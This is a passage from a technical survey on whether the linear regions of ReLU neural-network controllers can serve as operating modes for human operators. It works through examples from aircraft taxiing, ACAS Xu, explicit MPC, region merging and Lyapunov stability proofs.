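The remaining three of the five tests are that the controller behaves differently in each mode, that switches between modes are predictable, and that the division into modes stays the same when the implementation changes. These tests matter even for a controller small and slow enough for someone to list its regions and watch it pass through them, because a boundary between two regions may mean nothing to an operator.

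### One behaviour, many partitions

Extra activation boundaries like the one from the cruise control's cancelling units can lie anywhere. Ferlez and Shoukry (2019), in *AReN*, write the function |x|, the distance of x from zero, in two ways. The short form is max(−x, x), which bends only at 0. The long form is

max(−x, 3x + 4) − max(0, 4x + 4) + max(0, 2x).

The first two terms both bend at x = −1, and the bends cancel, so the sum is still |x| everywhere. Changing the constant in both terms from 4 to 40 moves this boundary to x = −10 without changing the function.

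Such boundaries do not separate linear regions in the strict sense, but a tiny change to the function can create a new region. Suppose an engineer adds 0.001 · max(0, e − 5) to the cruise control's throttle command. At a shortfall of 15 metres per second, the throttle opens by an extra 0.01 percentage points, which no driver could feel, but the controller now has four linear regions instead of three.

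A tiny change can also remove every region. The softplus is a smooth relative of the ReLU that outputs

ln(1 + e^(bz)) / b,

where b sets how sharply it bends. It differs most from the ReLU at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the softplus outputs ln 2 / b. With b = 100 the difference is at most 0.007. If softplus units replace the ReLUs in the three-unit controller from earlier, the errors of the first two units cancel and the third unit has an output weight of 2, so the command changes by at most 0.014. The gain now slides continuously from almost −2 to almost 0, so the controller has no linear regions at all. Yet its fixed points stay where they were to more than 40 decimal places. The system still recovers from x = 1.9 and still runs away from x = 2.1.

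In a deep network, each layer's error passes through the next layer and may grow, but a large enough b still makes the final error arbitrarily small on any bounded set of inputs. Every ReLU controller therefore has a smooth counterpart, with no linear regions, whose commands on that set differ from the original's by less than a motor can resolve.

The smooth three-unit controller still has something like a boundary at x = 1, since its gain goes from −1.99 to −0.01 between x = 0.95 and x = 1.05. Any faithful copy of the controller will have the same sharp bend. The size of the bend is therefore what matters, but a list of regions treats a boundary where the gain changes by 0.001 the same as one where it changes by 2.

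### Where a taxiing aircraft settles

Even a large bend in the command may not be what an operator most needs to know about. Vincent and Schwager analysed a system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. A ReLU network receives each image, reduced to a low resolution, and outputs a rudder angle that should bring the aircraft back to the centreline. The state has two variables, the sideways distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. They obey

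dp/dt = v sin θ and dθ/dt = (v/L) tan u,

where v is the speed, 5 metres per second, L is a fixed length and u is the rudder angle.

No physical formula gives the camera image for each state, so Vincent and Schwager approximated it with a second ReLU network based on images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A third network predicts the state a fifth of a second later. The controller and these two networks are chained into a single ReLU network that takes the current state and outputs the next one. For positions within 5 metres of the centreline and heading errors of up to 15 degrees, this combined network has the 93,298 regions that took 44 hours to list. They are regions of the whole closed loop, so some of the boundaries come from the camera and aircraft models rather than the controller.

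With the list complete, Vincent and Schwager looked for fixed points. In region i, the next state is Cᵢx + dᵢ, with a fixed matrix Cᵢ and a fixed offset dᵢ. At a fixed point, the next state equals the current one, so

(I − Cᵢ)x = dᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a small system of linear equations, which normally has exactly one solution. The solution counts only if it lies inside region i, because the law does not apply anywhere else. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of Cᵢ has a magnitude below 1, which means that small deviations die out. In a digital version of the three-unit example with steps of 0.1, the law for x below −1 is 0.9x. Its solution, 0, lies outside that region and is discarded there. The law for x above 1 is 1.1x − 0.2, and its solution, 2, lies inside the region and is unstable because 1.1 is greater than 1.

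Among the 93,298 regions of the taxiing system, this procedure found three fixed points, two stable and one unstable. At a fixed point the aircraft keeps rolling, but its sideways distance from the centreline and its heading no longer change. By the equations of motion, it must be pointing straight down the runway with the rudder centred. The two stable points therefore differ in sideways distance, so at most one can be on the centreline.

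Someone watching the aircraft would want to know which of the two tracks it will settle on. To find out which starting states lead to which track, Vincent and Schwager began with a small polyhedron around each stable point, such that every trajectory starting in the polyhedron converges to that point. They then computed which states enter the polyhedron in one step, which states enter the resulting larger set in one step, and so on for 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing. The two regions of attraction consist of 13,805 polyhedra, even though the program merged polyhedra wherever it could. The line separating the two outcomes need not follow the boundaries of the network's regions, and in the three-unit example the dividing point lay inside a region.

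The regions would be of little use to an observer. By a rough calculation, if they formed a regular grid, each would be about 3 centimetres wide and span a tenth of a degree of heading. An aircraft with a heading error of 5 degrees moves sideways by almost 9 centimetres between two updates, so it would skip over whole regions at every step while its destination stayed the same. The two outcomes would also be easier to predict than the regions. Position and heading are both visible from a cockpit, and a chart with those two axes could show which track each combination leads to. The chart would be only as accurate as the models used to make it, and a real camera in different light might produce different fixed points.

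Vincent and Schwager's pendulum is another case where the useful distinctions are few. They trained a ReLU network to model a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly from the bottom, and the network had 217 regions. They then calculated from which angles and speeds some choice of torque can keep the pendulum from ever passing through the hanging position or exceeding a speed limit. The resulting set consists of 958 polyhedra but has only three separate parts. In the middle part, the motor can stop the pendulum from swinging all the way down. In each outer part, it can hold the pendulum on one side of the bottom but can't bring it back up. A person could learn these distinctions quickly, but they describe what the motor can do regardless of the controller, so the three parts are not modes of a particular controller.

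### Modes that appear in the output

Some networks do have modes that people can see, but these modes are in the output. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Vincent and Schwager describe it as a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units. Each network has five inputs for the relative distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory the system can issue. One advisory, "Clear of Conflict", means that no manoeuvre is needed. The other four tell the aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply.

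Each output is a score, and the system issues the advisory with the best one. Inside a linear region, all five scores are affine, so advisories i and j tie where

(kᵢ − kⱼ)x + cᵢ − cⱼ = 0,

with kᵢ and cᵢ standing for the gains and offset of score i. This is a flat boundary that can pass straight through the middle of a region, and no ReLU switches there. For a minimal example, let the score for a warning be max(0, x) and the score for no warning be 1. The only unit switches at x = 0, where the advisory stays the same. The warning starts at x = 1, where no unit switches.

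By the rule of thumb, each network has about 20 billion regions but only five advisories. A single advisory must therefore cover an enormous number of regions, and several advisories can also occur within one region. An engineer could turn the ties between scores into ReLU boundaries by adding ten units, one to compute the difference between each pair of scores. The boundaries of the other 300 units would still not directly mark changes in the advisory.

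Advisories are also robust to small changes in implementation. If a replacement network changes no score by more than ε, the advisory can differ only where the two best scores were within 2ε of each other. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus units would shift the borders between advisories slightly but eliminate all the linear regions. Engineers state their safety requirements in terms of advisories. For example, Vincent and Schwager check that the network never advises "Clear of Conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

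The weakness of using advisories as modes is that an operator can read the current one from a display but can't calculate the five scores needed to predict the next. Most controllers also have no such labels, because their outputs are torques or throttle settings that vary continuously.

### Controllers whose regions have a meaning

In model predictive control (MPC), an engineer can say what each region represents. MPC uses a model of the machine to plan several commands ahead. At each step, it searches for the plan that minimizes an objective function while respecting all the limits, such as a motor's maximum force. It applies only the first command, measures the new state and plans again.

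A cart at position x moves to x + u in one step, where the command u must be between −1 and 1. A controller that plans one step ahead might minimise (x + u)² + u², which penalises both the remaining distance from zero and the effort. Without the limit, the best command is u = −x/2, which is within the limit when x is between −2 and 2. The best permitted command is 1 when x is below −2 and −1 when x is above 2. The controller therefore has three affine laws, and its regions correspond to pushing right at full power, staying within the limits, and pushing left at full power.

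The same reasoning works for any linear plant with quadratic costs and linear limits. After a change of variables, which Ferlez and Shoukry also use, the problem is to choose a list of planned commands z that minimises

½ zᵀHz subject to Gz ≤ W + Sx,

where x is the current state and H is a positive definite matrix. A constraint is active if the best plan meets it exactly, with no slack. Suppose someone already knows which constraints are active, and that these are independent of one another. Let Gₐ, Wₐ and Sₐ be their rows. The others can then be ignored, and the best plan satisfies

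Hz + Gₐᵀλ = 0 and Gₐz = Wₐ + Sₐx.

The numbers in λ, called multipliers, measure how hard each active constraint holds the plan back. These are linear equations, and their solution is

λ = −(GₐH⁻¹Gₐᵀ)⁻¹(Wₐ + Sₐx) and z = −H⁻¹Gₐᵀλ,

so both λ and the plan are affine in x. The assumption about which constraints are active is correct for a state x if no multiplier is negative and the plan respects all the other constraints. Those conditions are linear inequalities in x, so the states that meet them fill a polyhedron. Engineers call it a critical region, which *Neural Compression of Long ADMM Trajectory for Multiparametric Quadratic Program* (2026) defines as the set of all parameter values for which a certain combination of constraints is active at the optimum. Explicit MPC calculates all the critical regions in advance and stores them with their laws, so that the machine only has to look up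 the right one.

A critical region, like an activation region, corresponds to a string of yes-or-no answers, but each answer concerns a named limit. An operator could therefore learn the limits and combine them instead of learning every region. For a machine with one command and one limited output, an operator would need to know only four limits, the upper and lower limits on the command and on the output.

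A switch is also easier to predict when the boundary is an actuator limit. The weighted sum that determines the switch is then the command itself, so a gauge can show it approaching its maximum.

However, the limits apply to the whole plan. If the cart's controller plans two steps ahead with the same costs, its first command is −0.6x until that reaches the limit at x = 1.67. The second command in the plan reaches its limit at x = 3, so the controller now has five critical regions. But at x = 3 the cart pushes at full power on both sides of the boundary, and only the plan changes. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, note that two or more regions can have identical feedback laws. Ferlez and Shoukry likewise prove that a single largest region with one law can split into several convex ones, each with its own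 set of active constraints.

Planning further ahead adds constraints, which multiplies these combinations. Six planned commands and five predicted outputs, each with an upper and a lower limit, give 22 constraints. Each command or output can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or at neither, so there are at most 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints, according to *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026).

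Published region counts range from a handful to thousands. Karg and Lucia's example of an oscillator with a plan one step long has five regions. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) reports 162 for a randomly generated problem with two parameters, ten decision variables and 30 constraints besides simple bounds. In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021), Fabiani and Goulart studied masses joined by springs and dampers, with a plan of five steps. They found 2,235 regions with one actuator and 9,161 with two. For their larger systems, the calculation had not finished after an hour.

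Explicit MPC does not give a short list of modes if every critical region counts as one, but the limits that distinguish the regions could still provide a usable set of modes. For example, an operator can recognise "motor at full power", and this state matters because the machine can no longer push harder if something goes wrong.

### Does an imitating network keep the borders?

Engineers train neural networks to imitate MPC mainly because of the growing number of critical regions. They solve the planning problem for many sample states and train a network to reproduce the answers. If the network's regions matched the critical regions, they would have the same meaning.

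Karg and Lucia prove that a set of ReLU networks can represent any explicit MPC law exactly. They split each command into the difference of two convex functions and give each function its own network. In their five-region example, both convex functions have three pieces. They trained networks with three layers of three units on 1,000 points and accepted the result as exact once the largest error was below 0.001. As the softplus example showed, an error that small does not guarantee the same regions. Ferlez and Shoukry's algorithm chooses a network large enough for some setting of its weights to reproduce the MPC law exactly, but training still has to find that setting.

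In practice, engineers train networks to approximate the law, as Li and You (2026) point out in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*. Fabiani and Goulart measured how good such approximations are for six arrangements of their masses. They used an exact optimisation method to find the largest difference between the network's command and the MPC command, which always lies between −1 and 1. They did the same for the gains in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The last column gives the increase in a run's total cost, averaged over 1,000 starting states.

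| Critical regions | Neurons, including outputs | Largest command error | Largest gain error | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,235 | 41 | 0.002 | 0.17 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 9,161 | 42 | 0.007 | 0.02 | about 10⁻⁷ |
| unknown | 73 | 0.283 | 1.49 | about 10⁻⁵ |
| unknown | 62 | 0.009 | 0.04 | about 10⁻⁷ |
| unknown | 62 | 0.007 | 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴ |
| unknown | 63 | 0.031 | 0.8 | about 10⁻⁵ |

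In the third and sixth rows, the network's local control law clearly differs from the MPC law somewhere near the equilibrium, yet the machine performs almost equally well under either. The regions also cannot correspond one to one. The first network has 40 hidden units and at least four inputs, so by the rule of thumb it has about 100,000 regions across the whole input space, while the law it imitates has 2,235.

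Li and You prove that a network can keep the closed loop under control without matching the regions. Their bounds on the necessary width and depth depend on the dimensions of the planning problem and on its constraints, but not explicitly on the number of critical regions. A network that meets these bounds brings the state into a small set around the target, and the size of that set is proportional to the error. Their method also moves some borders deliberately. A small error could push a command past its limit, so they train the network on commands that stop slightly short of it. For the cart with the one-step plan, capping the command at 0.98 instead of 1 would shift the border from x = 2 to x = 1.96.

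Karg and Lucia's later paper on stability gives enough detail to compare individual borders. It trains a network with a single layer of ten units to imitate MPC for a system with a position s and a speed v. Around the target state, where no constraint is active, the exact controller uses one law, u = −0.25s − 0.83v. Multiplying out the published matrices shows that all four borders of this exact region have a meaning. On two of them, the actuator reaches its limit now, and on the other two it would reach its limit at the next step. The network also has a region around the target, but of a different shape:

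| | Exact region | Network's region |
|---|---|---|
| Range of positions at zero speed | −1.46 to 1.46 | −0.70 to 1.01 |
| Range of speeds at position zero | −1.21 to 1.21 | −1.23 to 0.61 |

The network's region also has four borders. Two lie fairly close to the lines where the actuator reaches its limit, tilted by about 2 and 9 degrees. This is some evidence that training places boundaries where the control law bends sharply because the command stops responding to the state. The other two are tilted by about 24 and 30 degrees from the lines for the next step and correspond to nothing in the exact controller. An operator who read all four borders as limits would be roughly right about only two. This is a single small network. A larger one might place a boundary near every important limit, but it would also have many other boundaries.

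Karg and Lucia then changed the controller's behaviour without moving any region boundary. The original network brought the system close to the target but left a small permanent error. They recalculated only the output layer's weights and offset, so that the control law in the region around the target became exactly the optimal one. The regions stayed the same because they depend only on the hidden layers, but the system now converged to the target.

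Engineers who need a controller to be accurate in a particular region tend to build that region's behaviour into its structure. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* approximates the 162-region law with a ReLU network of five units per layer, but adds a term that supplies the known exact law wherever no constraint is active, so the error there is close to zero. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) also gives its learned controller a special structure to remove errors near the target. The clipping layers described earlier build in the actuator limits, and an engineer could label the few units in those layers for an operator and ignore the network's other units.

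One might instead try to recover constraints from a finished network. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, draw on a theorem that makes this possible for every ReLU controller. Any continuous piecewise affine function is a linear combination of the solutions to some optimisation problem with linear costs and constraints. They work through a function with five pieces on the interval from 0 to 3. Its value is z₁ + z₂, where z₁ is as small and z₂ as large as these constraints allow:

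z₁ ≥ −x, z₁ ≥ x − 2, z₁ ≥ 3.5x − 5,

z₂ ≤ x, z₂ ≤ 1 − 0.5x, z₂ ≤ 5 − 2.5x.

Each of the five pieces has its own pair of active constraints. Between x = 2/3 and x = 1, for example, z₁ ≥ −x and z₂ ≤ 1 − 0.5x are active, which gives the law 1 − 1.5x. So regions can always be matched to active constraints after the fact, and the match alone proves nothing about the machine. An operator can look up a motor's maximum force and watch for it, but the limit 3.5x − 5 applies to a variable that exists only in the reconstruction.

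## Can many regions be merged into a few modes?

Many of a controller's regions differ too little to matter to an operator, so merging them could give a shorter list of modes that last longer. Engineers can merge some regions without changing the controller. To get a much shorter list, they have to accept errors, group inputs by outcome instead of by control law, or retrain the network.

### Regions with the same law

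Exact merging joins regions that have the same affine law. A program computes the gain and offset of every region, then groups the regions whose values agree up to rounding error. In the three-unit controller, patterns 010 and 100 share the law −2x, so they merge into one region that covers every x below 1. This reduces the number of regions from three to two. A system that starts at x = −3 then stays in one region all the way to the target, whereas before merging it changed region after 1.1 time units.

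Exact merging leaves every command the same, so anything an engineer has proved about the controller still holds. The result also passes the fifth test, because it depends only on the function the network computes. But exact merging can't join regions whose laws differ even slightly, so the simulated cheetah's controller, which used hundreds of different laws in one run, would still have hundreds of modes.

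Exact merging helps more when the commands are clipped. Wherever a single command is at its upper limit, the control law is the same constant, so all those regions merge into one mode that an operator would recognise as "motor at full power". The number of regions between the limits does not change.

Merged regions can also be hard to describe. Their union may have dents or holes, or consist of separate pieces, and then no single list of linear inequalities defines it.

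### Regions with similar laws

Neighbouring regions give the same command on their shared face, so extending one law a short way into the next region causes a small error. The earlier formula K′ − K = vaᵀ gives an error of |v| · s at a distance s beyond the face, if a has length 1. In the three-unit controller v is 2, so using the law −2x beyond x = 1 gives an error of 2(x − 1). Merging therefore causes little error when the slope changes little across the face or the region is thin.

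Small differences between neighboring regions can add up, though, so the first and last laws in a long chain may be very different. A merging program therefore has to compare the new law with the original command across the whole group. On each bounded polyhedron, the difference between them is affine, so its magnitude is largest at a corner, and a linear program can find the law whose worst error over all the corners is smallest.

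The engineer then treats the remaining error as a disturbance d, as Edwards and colleagues do for their small approximating networks. If the error in the velocity never exceeds ε, and no disturbance no larger than ε can push the merged model into a dangerous state, then the real system can't reach one either. The merged model may still reach dangerous states that the real system never would, which produces false alarms.

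Suppose an engineer considers only states between −1.4 and 1.4 in the three-unit example and uses the law −2x for all of them. The error is largest at x = 1.4, where it is 0.8, so the merged model is dx/dt = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.8. The velocity lies between −2.2 and −0.6 at x = 1.4, and between 0.6 and 2.2 at x = −1.4. The state therefore can't leave the range, and it ends up within 0.8 of zero.

Both conclusions are true of the original system, but the merged model can't show that the original's state goes all the way to zero, because a constant disturbance of 0.8 would hold the merged model's state at 0.8. Edwards and colleagues reduce this kind of loss by calculating a separate error bound for each discrete state. Here the error is zero below x = 1, and above x = 1 the state decreases at a rate of at least 0.2, which is enough to prove that it reaches zero. However, separate bounds require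 keeping the boundary at x = 1, which merging was meant to remove.

Over the wider range from −5 to 5, the error of the single law reaches 8. A disturbance of that size could drive the merged model out of the range from any starting state, so the model can't be used to prove anything about safety. Without the disturbance, the merged model's only fixed point is at zero, because merging removes the unstable one at x = 2.

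Predicting one particular trajectory is harder than proving that all of them stay within a range. Suppose the distance between two states of the original system grows at a rate of at most L times that distance. After a time t, the merged model's prediction is then off by at most

(ε / L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.017 after one time unit and 1.47 after five in the region above x = 1, where L = 1. Below x = 1, where L = −1, it never exceeds 0.01. Merging therefore adds little error where the closed loop pulls states together, and the most around unstable fixed points, where a small difference in state can change where the trajectory ends up.

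Edwards and colleagues trained small networks to approximate systems of equations, using a constant velocity in each discrete state, an affine law in each, or a single smooth rule for the whole domain. Their results give a rough idea of how many discrete states a given accuracy requires. The table shows averages over ten runs, and each error is the sum of the guaranteed error bounds for the individual state variables.

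| System | Constant velocities | Affine laws | One smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 5 states, error 0.22 | 7 states, error 0.09 | error 0.07 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 27 states, error 1.21 | 14 states, error 0.12 | error 0.08 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 73 states, error 1.97 | 24 states, error 0.12 | error 0.08 |

A constant velocity is the easiest law to explain, but in the last two systems it needed more discrete states than the affine laws and still gave errors at least ten times as large. Part of the gap may come from training, since Edwards and colleagues favoured speed over thoroughness for these networks. The smooth rule was slightly more accurate than the affine laws without using discrete states, but it took longer to analyse. For the last system, calculating where the system could go took 266 seconds on average, compared with about four for the affine version. In these examples,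 the discrete states mainly reduce computing time.

One of their test systems was a neural network with two state variables and three hidden layers of tanh units. A network of five ReLUs approximated it with four to seven discrete states and an error of 0.20. So a few affine laws can sometimes approximate a larger network, at least for a system this small.

Approximate merging can make the list of modes as short as desired, provided the resulting error is acceptable. It does less well on the other tests. When a control law curves gently, two merging programs can divide it at different places with almost equal error, and an operator would notice no change at either set of borders. If the merged laws replace the controller instead of only describing it, the command may also jump at a border, whereas the original command is continuous.

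### Regions with the same outcome

Regions can also be grouped by whether selected units are on or off, ignoring the rest. In the three-unit controller, grouping by the third unit alone gives two groups, x up to 1 and x above 1, which match the result of exact merging. Using k units gives at most 2^k groups, however large the network is, but each group usually contains many different laws.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for groups of regions that share an output property, such as the same advisory. They run the network on many inputs and record which units in one layer are on. They then train a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to predict the property from those units. Each path through the tree that leads only to inputs with the property gives a partial pattern of on and off units. A solver then checks whether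 every possible input with that pattern has the property, not just those in the data. If it finds a counterexample, they add more units to the pattern and check again.

They tried this on 384,221 inputs to one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and found 25 patterns. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs (28%), all with the advisory "Clear of Conflict", but the proof succeeded only after they had fixed 48 of that layer's 50 units. When they also fixed the units in the earlier layers, so that each pattern described a single convex set of inputs, they got 3,600 patterns for just 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per pattern. A group that is simple to describe in terms of the network's units can therefore be very complicated to describe in terms of what the aircraft's sensors measure.

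Gopinath and colleagues made some patterns more readable by fitting boxes inside them, with a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. One box gives "Clear of Conflict" for distances between 31,900 and 37,976, own speeds between 414 and 507, and a range of angles. A pilot could check a rule like this against instruments, and aviation experts confirmed that some rules were valid and new to them. But this box applies to only one exact speed and one exact heading of the other aircraft, so it covers a very small part of the possible encounters.

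*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version of the method that also allows thresholds other than zero. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, one on/off rule covered 16% of the relevant training images of the digit 2, and a threshold rule covered 81% of those of the digit 5. This comparison overstates the advantage of thresholds, because the threshold rule used a layer with one unit per digit and so nearly restated the network's answer.

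Groups of this kind differ in behaviour, as the third test requires, but only because a person chose that behaviour beforehand. For a throttle controller, an engineer would have to pick a property such as "throttle below 10%", and an operator could then use that property as the mode and ignore the patterns. The patterns fail the last two tests because an operator can't see the hidden units, and an equivalent network with different hidden units would have different patterns.

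### Removing units while keeping the fixed points

The number of fixed points limits how far regions can be merged. Each region's affine law normally has exactly one fixed point, which is a fixed point of the whole system only if it lies inside that region. Each region therefore contributes at most one, so a system with Q fixed points needs at least Q regions. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, prove this bound for fixed points that lie inside regions, not on their boundaries. Since P ReLUs have at most 2^P activation patterns, the system also needs at least log₂ Q ReLUs.

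By the same argument, the three-unit example needs at least two regions because it has fixed points at 0 and 2. Exact merging already reached that minimum. The taxiing aircraft has three fixed points, so the minimum is three regions, compared with the original 93,298, but reproducing the rest of the motion may take more than three.

Even a division into the fewest possible regions can be a poor set of modes. In the three-unit example, 1.9 and 2.1 share a region but have different outcomes. The same happens whenever an unstable fixed point that separates two outcomes lies inside a region, and an operator who knows only the region then can't predict the outcome.

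Tamura and Tanaka use the bound to guide merging in almost-linear recurrent neural networks. These networks learn to imitate a system from recordings of its behaviour. Their state is a list of numbers, 20 in this study, and a ReLU acts on only a few of them at each step, while the rest stay linear. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network with ten ReLUs, let it run, and record which regions it visits and where its fixed points are.
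2. Replace one ReLU, max(0, z), with plain z. Its boundary disappears, and regions that differed only in that unit merge.
3. Reject the change if it would merge two regions with different fixed points. Otherwise continue with another ReLU, until the program has tried every permitted combination.
4. Take the combinations that leave the fewest regions and retrain the network for each, starting from the original weights.

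Ten ReLUs have only 1,024 combinations, so the search takes about 0.2 seconds. It cut the number of visited regions from 31 to 5 in one example and from 61 to 6 in another.

The three-unit controller shows why retraining is necessary. Removing its meaningless boundary at x = −1 means making the first two units linear. The command below x = 1 then changes from −2x to −4x − 2, which moves the stable fixed point from 0 to −2/3, and the unstable fixed point at 2 disappears. Tamura and Tanaka phase out each selected ReLU gradually over the first 200 rounds of training, and train the reduced network to follow the original's states and activation patterns.

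They tested the method on four chaotic systems: three versions of Chua's electronic circuit and the Dadras system, whose trajectories trace four "wings". For each system they trained 30 original networks. They compared the reduced networks with small networks trained directly, using the number of ReLUs that worked best for direct training among the small numbers tested. A run counted as a success if the network visited the right number of fixed points and the target number of regions.

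| System | Fixed points | Target regions | Success, direct training | Success, merging and retraining | Fixed points in the right place after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 6 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

The method clearly beats direct training, but a network can count as a success without having its fixed points in the right place or reproducing the motion accurately. On the Dadras system, most fixed points were in the wrong place. The original networks already had this problem, so merging was not the only cause. The target for Dadras was six regions, one more than the theoretical minimum, because six was the smallest number that worked in practice.

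For the four-scroll circuit, the difficulty was finding a suitable merger. The program could reduce only 16 of the 30 original networks to seven regions, and the others counted as failures, so the success rate could not exceed 53%. The actual rate was 49%, so retraining nearly always worked once the program had found a merger. The choice of which units to make linear also matters. In a separate comparison on the three-scroll circuit, about 80% of runs succeeded with the units that the search selected, against 21% when Tamura and Tanaka made the same number of other units linear.

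Two further tasks required networks to remember two or three bits until an input pulse changed them. A network succeeded if it had one stable fixed point near each combination of stored values and no others. Merging and retraining raised the success rate from 48% to 92% with two bits and from 29% to 78% with three. These fixed points are the closest the study comes to useful modes, because each represents something a person can name, such as "first bit on, second bit off".

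Nobody seems to have tried the method on a controller. The fixed points belong to the closed loop, so an engineer would need a model of the machine as well as the network. In a network with several layers, making an early unit linear moves the boundaries of later units, which makes the merged regions harder to predict. The rule that protects fixed points would do little for a running robot, because its steady behaviour is a repeating cycle rather than a fixed point.

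Predicting a switch would also be difficult, because in the chaotic systems an observer sees only three of the network's 20 numbers, and the ReLUs act on the hidden ones. The data may not determine the boundaries well either. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe, 2026) notes that near a boundary several activation patterns can plausibly explain the same observations. Two equally good models of the same machine could therefore switch at different moments.

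### Starting with only a few laws

Wabartha and Pineau avoid merging by giving the controller a fixed number of laws from the start. In their HyperCombinator, a neural network called the selector uses the measurements to pick one law from a list. The chosen law multiplies the measurements by its gains and adds an offset that all the laws share. A final tanh keeps the command within its limits. Training adjusts the selector and the laws together.

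On 23 simulated control tasks, controllers with 8 laws scored 0.81 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, those with 64 laws scored 0.85, and an ordinary, unrestricted SAC controller scored 0.87. The 8-law controller scored at most 3% below the ordinary controller in 57% of the tasks. On Cheetah run, where the ordinary controller used about 950 laws in 1,000 steps, the controllers with 8 and 64 laws scored higher for the first million training steps, but the ordinary controller later overtook them.

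This is good evidence that most of an ordinary controller's laws are superfluous for the task, but it does not show that anyone could merge a finished controller's laws into eight. Wabartha and Pineau also tried to simplify a finished controller by training a network with 32 hidden units to copy a large one's actions on Cheetah run. They used a million recorded states, but every version failed at the task. Adding states that the small network had reached by itself did not help. They suspect that small copying errors at critical moments ruined the run. A merged controller might fail for the same reason, even if its average error were small.

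Having only a few laws does make some behaviour easier to see. In a maze, a four-legged robot with eight laws alternated between two of them when walking straight and between two others when turning. Both behaviours are easy to name, but each uses two laws. On a task in which a cart swings up and balances a pole, two of the eight laws were almost identical. So even a controller with eight laws can have more laws than distinct behaviours. Harder tasks may also need more laws. The 64-law controller performed well in all four mazes, while the smaller ones failed more often.

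On Cheetah run, the eight-law controller keeps each law for several steps and cycles repeatedly through the laws. This is a clear improvement, but each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so the laws still change too fast for a person to follow.

The largest obstacle is predicting switches between laws. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that the selector is not interpretable, so their method can show which law is active but not why. For Cheetah run, which has 17 measurements and six commands, the eight laws contain 816 gains, while the selector has about 2.1 million weights, so most of the controller's complexity is now in the selector. The method may also fail the fifth test, because another training run could divide the same behaviour among eight different laws.

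### Can people follow the result?

A simpler selector might solve this problem, and user studies give some idea of what it should look like. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than linear formulas or neural networks. People also found trees that test one measurement at a time easier than "oblique" trees, which test weighted sums. Weighted sums also define the boundaries of linear regions, so a rule such as "the speed is above 5 and the nose is pointing left" should be easier to follow than a list of region boundaries.

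It is less clear that such a selector would control a machine well. On the Cheetah run task, Wabartha and Pineau tested a tree with an affine law at the end of each branch, and it scored less than half as much as their eight-law controller. The older training algorithm may partly explain the low score, since an ordinary neural network trained with it did little better. When they trained the tree with SAC, it still seemed to fall short of the HyperCombinator. The splits in this tree used weighted sums, so a more readable tree would have been even more restricted.

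Kohler and colleagues also trained about 40,000 simpler controllers, including trees, linear rules and small neural networks, to copy large networks. On simple control tasks the copies almost always matched the originals, but on simulated robots they fell short on average, even with the best copying method. No single type of controller offered the best compromise between performance and interpretability on every task.

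Kohler and colleagues compared this many controllers without recruiting people by rewriting each one as a plain program that does one operation at a time. They used the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working through the calculation by hand, and the memory it occupies as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. The results broadly agreed with the user studies. A HyperCombinator with a large selector would do badly on both measures, even though it has few laws.

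Someone supervising a machine, unlike someone reading a program, needs the mode awareness that Sarter and Woods tested in a flight simulator. A similar experiment could use the maze robot. One group of observers would see which of the eight laws is active, another would see only "straight" or "turning", and both would predict what the robot does next.

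## What can the regions be used for in safety analysis?

Regions that fail as operating modes can still be useful as steps in a proof. A proof needs pieces that cover every state and have one simple law each. It doesn't matter how long the machine stays in a piece or whether anyone could recognise it, and an extra boundary where nothing changes only adds computing time. A computer can check thousands of regions one at a time and return a single conclusion, such as "every state in this range returns to the target", which people can use without learning the regions.

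### Proving that the machine returns to its target

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, much like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. It has to be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling along every trajectory. V can itself be a ReLU network, as it is for Samanipour and Poonawala, in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis using single-hidden-layer ReLU neural networks*. They overlay the regions of V on those of the closed loop. In each resulting piece, V = pᵀx + q and dx/dt = Ax + a, so V changes at the rate

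pᵀ(Ax + a).

This rate is affine in x, so one linear program finds its largest value in the piece. That value must be negative, or zero if it occurs at the target. A second linear program checks that V is positive.

For the three-unit controller from earlier, V = |x| can be used to prove that every state from −1.9 to 1.9 returns to zero. V bends at 0 and the controller's pattern changes at −1 and 1, which divides the range into four pieces. In the piece from 1 to 1.9, V changes at the rate x − 2, which is at most −0.1. The other three pieces also pass the check. If the range extends to 2.1, the largest rate in the last piece becomes +0.1, and the proof fails. The check therefore detects the unstable fixed point at 2, even though no region boundary lies there.

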